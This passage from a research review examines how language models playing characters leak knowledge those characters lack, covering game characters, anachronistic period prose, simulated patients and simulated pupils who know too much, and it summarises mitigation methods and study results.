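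List-first prompting has the model "list only what X can perceive and understand right now" and then reply from the list. In the game scenes, this cut net use by 64.7 per cent on average and lowered permitted use by only 2 points. The method works if the list is right, and Gemma-4-31B and three other models leaked almost nothing after writing lists that left out the hidden facts. But when the character heard speech in a language it didn't know, GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91 per cent of its lists. Six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39 to 93 per cent of cases. A developer can at least inspect the list before the character speaks.

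In self-filtering, the model rewrites the scene from the character's perspective before it replies. The character view does this without a model. The game's software already records what each character can access, so it can replace each hidden event with the part the character could still observe. If Alex hides a glove behind the character's back, the prompt includes only that Alex appears to put something away.

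Zhang compared these methods on six open-weight models in 48 minimal scenes. Each cell gives net use in points, then permitted use in per cent:

| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
| Field plus a prose rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| Self-filtering | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
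| Character view | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

When self-filtering, the models left in much of the speech the character didn't hear, and they also cut foreign-language speech the character understood. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one scene to "Casey says something in Japanese" although the character knew Japanese.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, describe a similar problem in theory-of-mind tests. An earlier method, SimToM, had models delete the events a character didn't know about before answering a question about the character's beliefs. Jeon and Lee argue that the strict output format leads models to delete the wrong events. They instead had the model write freely about what the character does and does not know. On one set of false-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 96.5 per cent with their method and 91.5 per cent with SimToM, while GPT-3.5 scored 86.0 and 70.4 per cent. It is uncertain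 how well this would work in role play, because most models in Zhang's game scenes still leaked when the prompt included a plain sentence about the character's ignorance. The developer wrote that sentence, though, and it might work better if the model wrote it.

Across all 11 models, the character view lowered average net use in the minimal scenes from 60.7 points to zero. This was expected, because a model cannot repeat a made-up fact that isn't in its prompt. Permitted use did not fall, which is the more informative result. The view also kept the parts of hidden events that the character could observe. In four of the models, characters mentioned the visible part in 100 per cent of replies under the character view, compared with 32 per cent when Zhang deleted the whole event.

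Other developers already separate information in this way. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), which simulates group conversations, puts a private message only into its recipients' prompts. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a werewolf game in which only the game engine stores everyone's true role. Tang and colleagues' memory system, ReverieMem, does something similar for novels.

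The character view depends on an accurate record of who can access what, and real perception is usually partial. Someone who knows no Spanish may still catch a name or a word like "hotel". Zhang excluded foreign words that resemble English ones, so in these scenes the software could safely replace the whole sentence. In a real game, replacing the whole sentence would make the character miss what a monolingual English speaker would pick up.

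### Why models say what their characters missed

Zhang suggests the habit may come from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice, so models may have learned to use all of this information when continuing a scene. The similar results for role play and authorship fit this idea.

Some independent evidence suggests that models can pick up such habits from text. Zhou and colleagues had pairs of characters try to find out whether they had a friend in common. When a single model wrote both parts, the friend's name came up 13 per cent of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39 per cent when a separate agent played each character. After further training on the single-model scripts, GPT-3.5 copied this shortcut even when it had no access to the other character's list of friends.

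But unlike most novels, those scripts contained the fault. A novelist may tell the reader what the Spanish speakers said, but a character who knows no Spanish will not normally report it in the next line. A model that had learned well from novels should limit a character's dialogue to what the character knows. Learning from fiction also doesn't easily explain why Gemma's behaviour depends on the layout of a data file.

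The similarity between role play and authorship also fits a simpler explanation, that the model answers the companion's question because the answer is in the prompt, whatever part the model is playing. *Can You Keep a Secret?* offers a related hypothesis, that a model has to attend to a secret to avoid it, which lets the secret influence the text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept a model was told to suppress was still recoverable from its internal activations, though less so than one it was free to mention. Suppression may well be imperfect inside every model, but the proprietary models show that it can be good enough to stop a character from naming the fact.

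In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models of 7 to 14 billion parameters short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied parts of the activations from one run into another to see which parts controlled the answer. One part held the colour, whether believed or real. A separate part, which they call a router, determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or the truth. When the question mentioned neither Anna nor reality, the models usually gave the true colour.

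The companion's question, "What did they say?", doesn't mention the character's perspective either, so a model might answer it with what was really said. The state probe is about the character, and models mostly get it right. This may explain the difference, but Steele and colleagues studied sentence completion rather than role play. The explanation also doesn't account for why net use was still 52.7 points when the companion asked whether the character had caught the words.

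Zhang measured only what the models wrote, so the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found that when a story says one character can see another, the models they studied form an internal marker for that relation and later use it to retrieve what the observer saw. Researchers could look for the same marker during role play to tell whether a model that leaks never works out what its character perceived, or works it out but doesn't use it.

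The scenes are also short, come from templates and contain only one hidden fact. In the minimal scenes, the character has almost nothing else to talk about, which probably makes leaks more likely than in a busy tavern with twenty other topics. But a long game requires the model to keep track of who heard what over many hours, and a model that kept one flagged secret in these scenes might make mistakes when there are fifty.

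## Keeping to a character's vocabulary

A character who reveals no hidden fact may still talk like somebody else. For example, a stable boy who has seen a horse go lame might report "a probable fracture of the left foreleg". Changing the hidden fact won't reveal this problem. The tester needs to know how such a boy would talk, and most researchers who have studied the problem compare a model's text with text by real people. A character's language can go wrong in at least three ways: the words may come from the wrong period, they may be too technical or advanced for the speaker, or the voice may stay the same whatever is happening.

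### Mind style

Roger Fowler, who objected to separating language from the rest of a perspective, coined the term "mind style" in *Linguistics and the Novel* (1977) for the way a text's language consistently conveys how one particular mind understands the world. The standard example is William Golding's *The Inheritors*, most of which follows a Neanderthal called Lok. When a man shoots at him with a bow, Lok, who doesn't know what a weapon is, sees a stick grow shorter at both ends and then shoot out to its full length. A twig then appears in the tree beside his face.

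The linguist M. A. K. Halliday analysed the grammar of such passages in a 1971 essay. He found that people move about but rarely act on objects, and that the subject of a clause is often a thing or a part of the body. Near the end, when the novel turns to the newcomers who made the bow, clauses in which people act on objects become common. Lok's weak grasp of cause and effect therefore shows in the sentence structure as well as in the missing word "bow".

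The Living Handbook of Narratology makes a similar point about Joyce's small boy, whose viewpoint shows in the simple, repetitive syntax as well as in the word "glass". In another of its examples, a boy says "My father towered above me." The father need not be tall, since "towered" conveys the boy's angle of view and perhaps his fear. A model that only replaced hard words with easy ones could miss both the syntax and what the verb conveys.

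### Words from the wrong period

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told it the date and gave it either one or twenty examples of period prose. A classifier they had trained to date texts then estimated when each continuation was written.

GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose. The scores here measure how far the distribution of a model's estimated dates differs from that of the real passages, with 0 meaning the two are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after further training on about two thousand period passages.

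Expert readers were harder to fool than the classifier. For this test, the researchers chose topics that people understood differently then, such as beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Each reader saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a period source:

| Source of the answer | Share of readers' choices (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 56 |
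| GPT-4o-mini with further training on period prose | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 |

Readers who couldn't tell the difference would have chosen each source about a quarter of the time. The test doesn't isolate vocabulary, because an answer could also fail on its facts or attitudes.

An earlier attempt, in which experts judged whether single answers were plausible, had worked badly. The experts agreed only moderately and often had to do research before deciding. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which a writer in 1914 could not have completed without later knowledge.

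Newer models have largely solved the problem of sounding like the right decade. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question came with a context, such as an American ladies' magazine of 1871. They scored free answers in three ways:

- Date fidelity: a classifier estimates when the answer was written. A score of 100 means that its errors look like those it makes on real passages of the same date and length.
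- Fit: for the questions that ask for a new passage or line of dialogue, a judge model compares the answer with real passages and with wrong ones. The researchers set the scale so that a real passage scores 90 on average.
- Authenticity: a second classifier tries to tell human prose of the period from models' imitations.

| Model | Date fidelity | Fit | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 26.0 | 5.7 |
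| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, further trained on period texts | 98.9 | 53.8 | 88.4 |
| Talkie-1930, tuned to follow instructions | 87.7 | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 71.4 | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra's date fidelity is almost perfect, but its answers fit their context much less well than real passages do. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate the features that distinguish old prose from modern prose. They make characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and may make women exaggeratedly pious. The researchers advise against giving the authenticity score much weight because further training raises it so easily. That training also lowered GPT-4.1's score for filling gaps in period passages from 65.6 to 38.9.

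Talkie-1930's makers trained it only on text written before 1930, so it should have few later words to leak, but it still tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century. Excluding later text doesn't by itself teach a model how the language of 1850 differed from that of 1925.

As with Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, the models were better at recognising the limit than at keeping to it. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below half marks and showed each one, alongside the real passage, to the model that wrote it. The reasoning models picked the real passage 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

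### Words above the speaker's level

Early experiments with simulated children looked encouraging. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) ran 1,296 conversations in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played a child aged one to six. They measured the length and complexity of the child's replies, using how far a computer could compress the text as a rough guide to complexity. Both rose mostly between ages one and two, then levelled off. Real children go from joining two words at age two to using complex sentences at four, so the simulated children matched them only loosely.

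In one conversation, the model played a one-year-old whose mother asked where a puppet called Maxi would look for his chocolate, which someone had moved from the cupboard while he was out. The child replied, "Cup-cup! Choco!" This was convincing baby talk, but it correctly answered a question that three-year-olds often get wrong, so the model had limited its vocabulary without limiting its reasoning. In some other replies, it dropped the child's voice and added a note in brackets about what children of that age can understand.

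*Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) compared the speech of simulated children with transcripts of real children. GPT-4o and Llama 3 reproduced the main trends, such as longer sentences and more abstract words at older ages. Adding three examples to the prompt brought both models closer to the real children.

Teachers have found simulated pupils less convincing. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had held an average of about 35 maths tutoring conversations each with simulated sixth-graders. The teachers found the pupils' replies too technical and complex. The pupils also talked too much, supplying 68 per cent of the words, compared with 12 to 34 per cent for real students in transcripts of maths classes and one-to-one language lessons. This comparison is rough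 because the settings differ. The pupils were simulated with GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Teachers in the larger project from which the interviews came had nonetheless rated 79 per cent of conversations as typical of a sixth-grader.

Even a newer model with a good prompt may not write like a particular learner. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on writing by people learning English, first on records from 200 learners and then on a single learner's records. The first stage was necessary because the median learner in the collection had written only three essays. The resulting simulators matched their learners' rates and types of error better than GPT-5.4 did when prompted to play the same learners.

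Medical schools use actors to play patients, and some now use language models. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the doctor's side of 21 recorded consultations about breathing problems and compared their replies with the actors' over 1,095 turns. The actors averaged 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but several models averaged around 40 words, and Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7.

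All ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the actors. They also used fewer interjections, which include fillers and hesitations. The models used between 0.48 and 0.96 per turn, compared with the actors' 1.12, even though most of the models' replies were longer. The actors are only a stand-in for real patients, and the researchers did not check whether doctors or students notice these differences.

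The prompts in Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues' study, which did not count medical terms, show one way such terms could enter a character's speech. The sample patient profile given to the model uses both "gunk" and "sputum" for what the patient coughs up, but a patient would probably say only "gunk". Technical words can therefore come from the prompt as well as from training.

Developers of simulated patients try to prevent this with instructions. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), the simulator adjusts its vocabulary to the patient's health literacy, so a patient who knows little about medicine might say "the little white heart pill" instead of "atenolol 50 mg".

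### Losing the level during a conversation

A model may start at the right language level and then drift away from it. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, simulated 360 nine-turn Spanish lessons using four small open-weight models. In each lesson, the same model played tutor and student, with separate chat histories. They prompted the tutor to keep its grammar and vocabulary to A1, B1 or C1, the beginner, intermediate and advanced levels of a European scale of language ability.

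The tutors' messages were harder to read at higher levels, as intended. On a readability score based on syllables per word and words per sentence, C1 messages were 12 to 17 points harder than A1 messages. But messages at all levels generally became harder to read as the lesson went on, and the differences between levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this "alignment drift".

An alternative explanation for why the levels converged is that the student's prompt did not mention a level. A "beginner" who wrote fluent Spanish could have led the tutor to use more complex language, and Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan accept that they can't rule this out. Conversations also naturally become more complex after the first greeting, but that doesn't explain the convergence, because a greeting is simple at any level and one would expect the differences to grow from there.

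The tutor was also speaking to a beginner rather than playing one. A model playing the beginner might drift in the same way, but the analysis covered only the tutor's messages.

### A voice that never changes

Tang and colleagues use the term "stylistic monotony" for a character whose manner is the same in every situation. In the first Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes greets Watson excitedly, having just made a discovery in an experiment, and moments later calmly infers that Watson has been in Afghanistan. A model whose prompt describes Holmes as cold and analytical will probably produce only the calm manner. Readers would still recognise him, and every word might be one that Holmes would use.

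Monotonous dialogue is closer to over-suppression, because the model reveals none of its own knowledge but omits ways of speaking that the character has. Tang and colleagues attribute the monotony to the usual character profile, which is a fixed list of traits. They instead store patterns tied to situations, such as "Lestrade in cautious deference to Holmes", with excerpts from the novel that show how he talks in that situation.

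Few studies measure this fault directly. Tang and colleagues had a judge model compare their stories on broad qualities such as character fidelity and writing quality, so a better score does not necessarily mean a more varied voice. A more direct test would be to give readers a character's lines without the scene and ask whether he is, say, elated or under threat. If readers can tell from the novelist's lines but not from the model's, the model's voice is too flat.

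### Why a word list is not enough

The obvious automatic check is to compare a character's words against a list of those the character may use. This would catch a Roman who says "smartphone", but it would miss a sentence that uses only allowed words to express an idea the character would not have had.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues compare two explanations of why blood flows. A medical textbook from 1888 says, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model writes that the "primary driver" is the heart's contraction and relaxation. All the model's words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" is rare before 1960. It also implies a different idea of causation, because it allows for other causes where "the real cause" excludes them.

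A list of phrases with dates would catch that example, but not every case. Suppose a model narrating from Lok's perspective writes, "The man bent the stick to make the twig fly at Lok." Every word is simple, but the sentence explains how the bow works, which Lok doesn't understand.

Simulated patients can have the same problem. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports that replies from an existing simulator, PatientSim, often contained enough detail for a diagnosis. A patient may use only everyday words but still organise them as a doctor would, by volunteering where the pain is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it worse. Clinicians found the patients more realistic after the researchers made their descriptions vaguer. The researchers also made other changes, such as letting some patients offer their own diagnosis, so vagueness may not explain all of the improvement.

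A list of permitted words also can't detect when a text lacks the specialist words its character would use. Underwood and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 a model's imitation of an 1870s fashion column, which described the sleeves of a dress without naming any fabric or type of sleeve. Claude identified it as a fake because a real columnist would have told readers what to ask for in the shop.

In other cases, a word list would flag acceptable words. Golding writes that the dead tree by Lok's ear "acquired a voice" when the arrow hits it. Lok would never say "acquired", but the narrator may, because the sentence still presents the event as Lok understands it. James does the same throughout *What Maisie Knew*. Checking vocabulary therefore requires first establishing who is speaking.

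Even when the character is the speaker, the right word list depends on that person's life. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) uses a second prompt to correct its simulated patients' replies. Under that prompt, patients don't know exact medical terms or dosages, but a patient whose profile lists metformin, a diabetes drug, must mention it. These rules are compatible because people who take a pill every morning often know its name.

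## Simulated learners who are too competent

A simulated pupil can sound like a child and still know too much, like the one-year-old who used baby talk to say where a puppet would look for its chocolate. Test developers and teacher trainers also need the pupil to make a child's mistakes. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of having a broadly capable model play someone with partial knowledge. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expertise still shapes its replies even when a prompt tells it to act like a novice.

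Telling a model to act as a weak student often changes its answers very little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models answer questions from the SAT, a medical licensing exam and an English reading test, with and without such an instruction. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On SAT maths, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 90.7 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 91.4 to 91.9. The prompts included little about what a weak student gets wrong, so the models had to work that out.

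Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested 11 models on 489 questions from a US national assessment. Naming a school grade in the prompt changed how well the models performed, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades.

### What a simulator should specify

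Yuan and colleagues want every developer of a simulated student to publish an Epistemic State Specification, which states:

- what knowledge, strategies and resources the learner has at a given moment;
- which misconceptions or incomplete procedures produce the learner's errors;
- whether instruction changes any of this, and how.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a simulated pupil with such a profile, a third-grader named Raphael. Teachers talk to him to practise finding out how a pupil thinks. Raphael understands place value but not regrouping. Like the pupil who answered 26 to 52 − 38, he takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. If a teacher walks him through regrouping, he follows the directions but goes back to his own method on the next problem.

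Raphael's explanations should fit this mistake, but he should still get what he knows right. He has memorised subtraction facts up to 20, so he should say that 18 − 9 is 9, even though his column method would give 11.

Yuan and colleagues also grade simulators on a scale from E0 to E4. At E0, the developer specifies nothing. An E1 learner has fixed limits, an E2 learner has a state that the system updates, and an E3 learner has explicit misconceptions that cause its errors. An E4 learner is fitted to data from real learners. Each level includes the requirements of the lower ones.

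Pupils like Raphael, who has an explicit misconception but isn't supposed to learn, are hard to place on this scale. He has what E3 requires but not the changing state that E2 requires. Yuan and colleagues themselves give E3 to a simulator called Generative Students, although they describe no changing state in it. The scale combines where errors come from with whether the learner changes, so the three-part specification is more informative than the grade. Yuan and colleagues also did not measure whether simulators that follow their proposal leak less.

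### Fifth-graders who read too well

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who had given 71,789 answers to questions about short texts. They used about half of the pupils as the target for the simulations and the other half to measure how much two groups of real pupils differ.

For each of the 1,198 pupils in the target group, a model answered the same questions. The prompt told it to answer as a typical fifth-grader in Norway and added, "The student may not always answer correctly." The real pupils' mean accuracy was 0.687, while the six models scored between 0.956 and 0.985. Balog and Bakken tried writing the prompt in Norwegian for two models, and it made almost no difference.

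The answers are in the text, which the children had also read, so the models didn't need any fact the children lacked. Their advantage was reading skill far above a ten-year-old's.

Balog and Bakken also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how scores were spread within each group. If someone tossed a coin to choose between two groups, picked a member of that group at random and told you only that member's score, the divergence would measure how much you learned from the score about which group it came from. It is zero if both groups have the same distribution of scores, and highest if no score occurs in both.

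The score distributions of the two groups of real pupils diverged by 0.006. The models' distributions diverged from the real one by 0.634 to 0.773, and that of random guessers by 0.518. Guessing came closer than any model because guessers' scores vary widely and overlap with those of weaker pupils, whereas the models' scores cluster near the maximum. The guessers' mean score of 0.378, however, was slightly further from the real mean than any model's.

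### A limit on memory

Balog and Bakken then limited how much of the text a model could use:

1. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts that it expects to need. It does not answer any questions yet.
2. The program removes the text from the model's input.
3. The model answers each question as a fifth-grader, using only its four facts.

One text is about New Year's traditions, and a question asks what colour of underwear people in Brazil wear to wish for love. A model whose four facts don't include the answer has to guess, unless it knows the custom from training. The limit of four comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate of how many items adults can hold in working memory.

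In another version, the model sees the question before it chooses which facts to keep, and it may keep only two. This imitates a pupil who scans the text for the answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column gives the rank correlation between the questions' difficulty for the simulated pupils and for the real ones, where 1 means the same order of difficulty.

| Simulated pupils | Gap in mean accuracy | Divergence of scores | Correlation of difficulty |
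|---|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils, for comparison | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.845 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.319 |
| Told to act as a fifth-grader | 0.279 | 0.679 | 0.179 |
| Told to get 65–70 per cent right | 0.277 | 0.661 | 0.210 |
| Correct answers made wrong at random | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.065 |
| Four facts, chosen by the model | 0.037 | 0.093 | 0.297 |
| Four facts, drawn at random from twelve | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.266 |
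| Two facts, chosen after seeing the question | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.304 |

The four-fact limit reduced Llama's accuracy gap from 0.279 to 0.037. It helped every model, but GPT-5.4 still had a gap of 0.129. Asking models for a particular accuracy did not work reliably. It hardly affected Llama but reduced Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's gap from 0.285 to 0.073.

Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose. The improvement therefore comes mainly from how much of the text the model loses, rather than from its judgment of what a child would remember. The test is somewhat limited because the model had already selected the twelve facts as important. Facts drawn from anywhere in the text might have given a different result.

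### What a matching score leaves out

A simulator can have the same distribution of scores as real pupils but reach its answers in a very different way. In the table, making correct answers wrong at random gives a divergence of 0.102, almost as good as the memory limit's 0.093, but children don't read a text perfectly and then get random answers wrong. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) warns more generally that comparing scores can mislead, because two groups with similar scores may know different things.

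The results don't show that the memory limit captures what makes a text hard for a child. Its order of difficulty has a correlation of 0.297 with the real pupils' order, compared with 0.065 for random spoiling and 0.319 for random guessing. Guessing presumably does well because a guesser rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and the real pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest.

Balog and Bakken accept much of this objection. Their simulated reader selects facts sensibly and paraphrases them accurately, while a real ten-year-old may remember a trivial detail, miss the point or misremember. They claim only that limiting the amount of information brings the results closer to real pupils', and the evidence supports this claim.

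Simulated pupils may be good enough for some purposes even if they make mistakes for different reasons than children do. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models role-play classrooms of pupils with varying ability, then used the results to estimate how hard maths questions would be for real pupils. They found this promising under the right conditions, although the same models judged difficulty poorly when asked directly. A test developer can use such estimates whatever the reasons for the simulated pupils' mistakes, but a teacher learning to diagnose errors needs to practise on mistakes made for the reasons children make them.

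Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, had models write the pupil's next reply in real maths tutoring conversations. On 82 to 93 per cent of the turns where the real pupil made an error, role-playing models made none.

One proposed method replaces role play with prediction. The model uses the learner's earlier answers to describe the learner in the third person and predict how they will handle the next problem. A program turns the prediction into rules for the reply, such as keeping it to one sentence or making a particular error at a particular step, and the model then writes the reply.

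In one problem, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, because the slower leg takes longer. The method predicted that a third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real child did get it wrong, while the role-playing models all answered 12. Predicting such an error requires knowing the correct solution and where the child will depart from it, so the model can use its knowledge rather than having to suppress it.

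On a Brazilian science exam, the prediction step kept the simulated students' average close to that of real students (0.384 versus 0.394). Without it, the simulated average rose to 0.802.

In the tutoring conversations, Jiang and colleagues counted a real error as reproduced if a simulated one matched it in the type of knowledge involved, the stage of the solution and the cause. These categories are broad, so two errors can match without being the same mistake. Their method reproduced 31.5 per cent of real errors in one collection and 56.5 per cent in another. It also produced many errors that the real pupils didn't make. Judging from the reported scores, only about a quarter of the simulated errors in the second collection matched a real one.

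### Leaks in conversation with a teacher

Jiang and colleagues predicted each reply from what the real pupil had said so far. In teacher training, however, a simulated pupil must continue from its own earlier replies as the teacher keeps asking questions that may draw out the right answer.

Xu and colleagues studied 130 conversations between teachers and three simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil utterances. Besides Raphael, the pupils were a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting, and Caleb, a fifth-grader who identifies a mystery powder by testing five properties. Caleb thinks all five tests are equally important and doesn't realise that fewer could have been enough.

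The researchers use "competence leakage" for knowledge or problem-solving skill beyond the pupil's profile, and divide it into two kinds:

- Knowledge leakage: a teacher asks how many apples are left if you take 30 from 325, and Raphael says 295. His own method gives 315.
- Metacognition leakage: Raphael says he went wrong by "subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time." He has the misconception, but he shouldn't be able to recognise it as one.

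Knowledge leakage made up 66.9 per cent of the violations in the subtraction task, 55.4 per cent in the powder task and 36.5 per cent in the adding task. Metacognition leakage made up 12.4, 10.7 and 7.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues selected conversations in which human annotators had already found at least one violation, so these figures don't measure how often simulated pupils leak. They also don't show that awareness of an error is easier for a model to hide than knowledge, because the researchers didn't control how often teachers asked questions that invited each kind of leak.

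Xu and colleagues describe excess competence as the main problem in all three tasks. But in the adding task, the two kinds of leakage together account for at most 44 per cent of violations. The rest include over-suppression, which also occurred in subtraction. For example, when asked to take 70 from 120, Raphael says he doesn't know, although his method gives 150.

The researchers then returned to moments at which Raphael and Caleb had leaked, and tested whether models would violate the profile there again. They presented each moment in four ways. The percentages are for GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had played both pupils in the original conversations:

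| What the model receives besides the profile | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher's question | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The earlier conversation, inside its instructions | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| A new conversation, with its own replies as the pupil | 70.0 | 33.3 |

Testing Raphael only with single questions would underestimate how often he leaks at these moments. But the table doesn't show that conversation in general causes leaks. Xu and colleagues chose moments at which this model had already failed after the same conversation, so restoring that conversation also restores the conditions of the failure. An earlier leak in the transcript could also lead the model to leak again. The leak rates are lower in the new conversations, which don't contain the old replies. This fits that explanation, though the rates are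 still higher than for single questions.

Most of the other models also violated the profile least often when asked a single question. More capable models generally violated it less often. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 had slightly fewer violations on single questions but more in all three kinds of conversation.

### Pupils who accept any correction

A teacher in training also needs a pupil who doesn't give up a mistake after a vague hint. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested for this in simulated pupils who, unlike Raphael, are supposed to learn from a good explanation. They use the term "misconception faithfulness" for keeping a misconception until feedback addresses it.

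Each test starts with a problem and a wrong answer that comes from a known misconception. The simulated pupil then receives one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addresses a different but plausible one, and generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. The Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the proportions of pupils who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A pupil who switches only after targeted feedback scores 1. One who always switches scores 1 − ½(1 + 1) = 0, and so does one who never switches.

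On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B switched after 91 per cent of targeted, 89 per cent of misaligned and 73 per cent of generic feedback. Its score of 0.91 − ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.10 was one of the better results. Five of the seven models scored between 0 and 0.02, because they switched more than 90 per cent of the time after every kind of feedback. Asking them to consider whether the feedback fitted their approach made little difference.

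The replies suggest that the models were solving the problems from scratch. In one case, the pupil had answered 13 to |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The misaligned feedback warned against splitting the expression inside the bars. The simulated pupil replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, though the feedback hadn't mentioned this.

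Do and colleagues gave the models only the problem, the wrong answer and the information that the pupil believed it, without describing the misconception. By the standards of Yuan and colleagues, this pupil is badly underspecified, and a profile as detailed as Raphael's might produce better scores. But the missing description can't fully explain the results. In another version, the models first had to explain the wrong answer, and the stronger ones often gave an explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it after any feedback.

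Do and colleagues did not test any children, so it is also unclear what score a real child would get. Some children find their own mistake when a teacher says only "try again", so a perfect score of 1 may be unrealistic.

Training changed the models' behaviour considerably. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write replies in which pupils corrected themselves after targeted feedback but otherwise kept their answer, argued or were confused. They trained two small models on these replies. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on a set of real multiple-choice questions, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 0.447 and 0.090. The models still usually corrected themselves after targeted feedback, but did so much less often after the other kinds. The gains partly carried over from one set of problems to the other.

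Further training with rewards for selective correction usually raised the scores again, so a model can learn to respond selectively. But this isn't evidence that the model responds as children do, because the example replies came from another model following the researchers' rule.

### Learning from one student's records

Yang and colleagues trained their simulators, StudentSim, on the records of real learners. They simulated 30 chess players and 15 maths students, as well as the English learners. They measured how well a simulator predicted a learner's responses and how well it took up a tutor's guidance.

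In chess, the simulators predicted 51.5 per cent of the players' moves, compared with 23.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 when it was given each player's history. In one position, three players each made a different move, and their simulators predicted all three. The advantage was much smaller in maths, where the simulators chose the student's actual answer 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

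After a tutor's guidance, the maths simulators corrected 91.8 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 71.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues count this as a strength, but they measure only whether the simulator reaches the correct answer, not what the real student did next. Because the guidance always points towards the correct answer, a simulator that corrected itself after any remark could score 100 per cent on this measure and zero on the Selective Flip Score.

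Yang and colleagues also used a simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding the tutor when its advice led the simulated player to a better move. Experienced players judged 90.5 per cent of this tutor's replies free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6 per cent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. This is encouraging, but the first tutor, unlike the second, was also penalised for misdescribing the board, which could explain much of its advantage in accuracy.

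## Simulated survey respondents and users

A tester can tell that a simulated pupil knows too much when it gets a sum right that it shouldn't be able to do, but survey questions often have no right answer. Suppose a model plays a bus driver who has never heard of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, and the driver rates it 4 out of 7. The rating alone doesn't show whether the model's knowledge of the supplement affected it.

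### Ratings of things the respondent has never heard of

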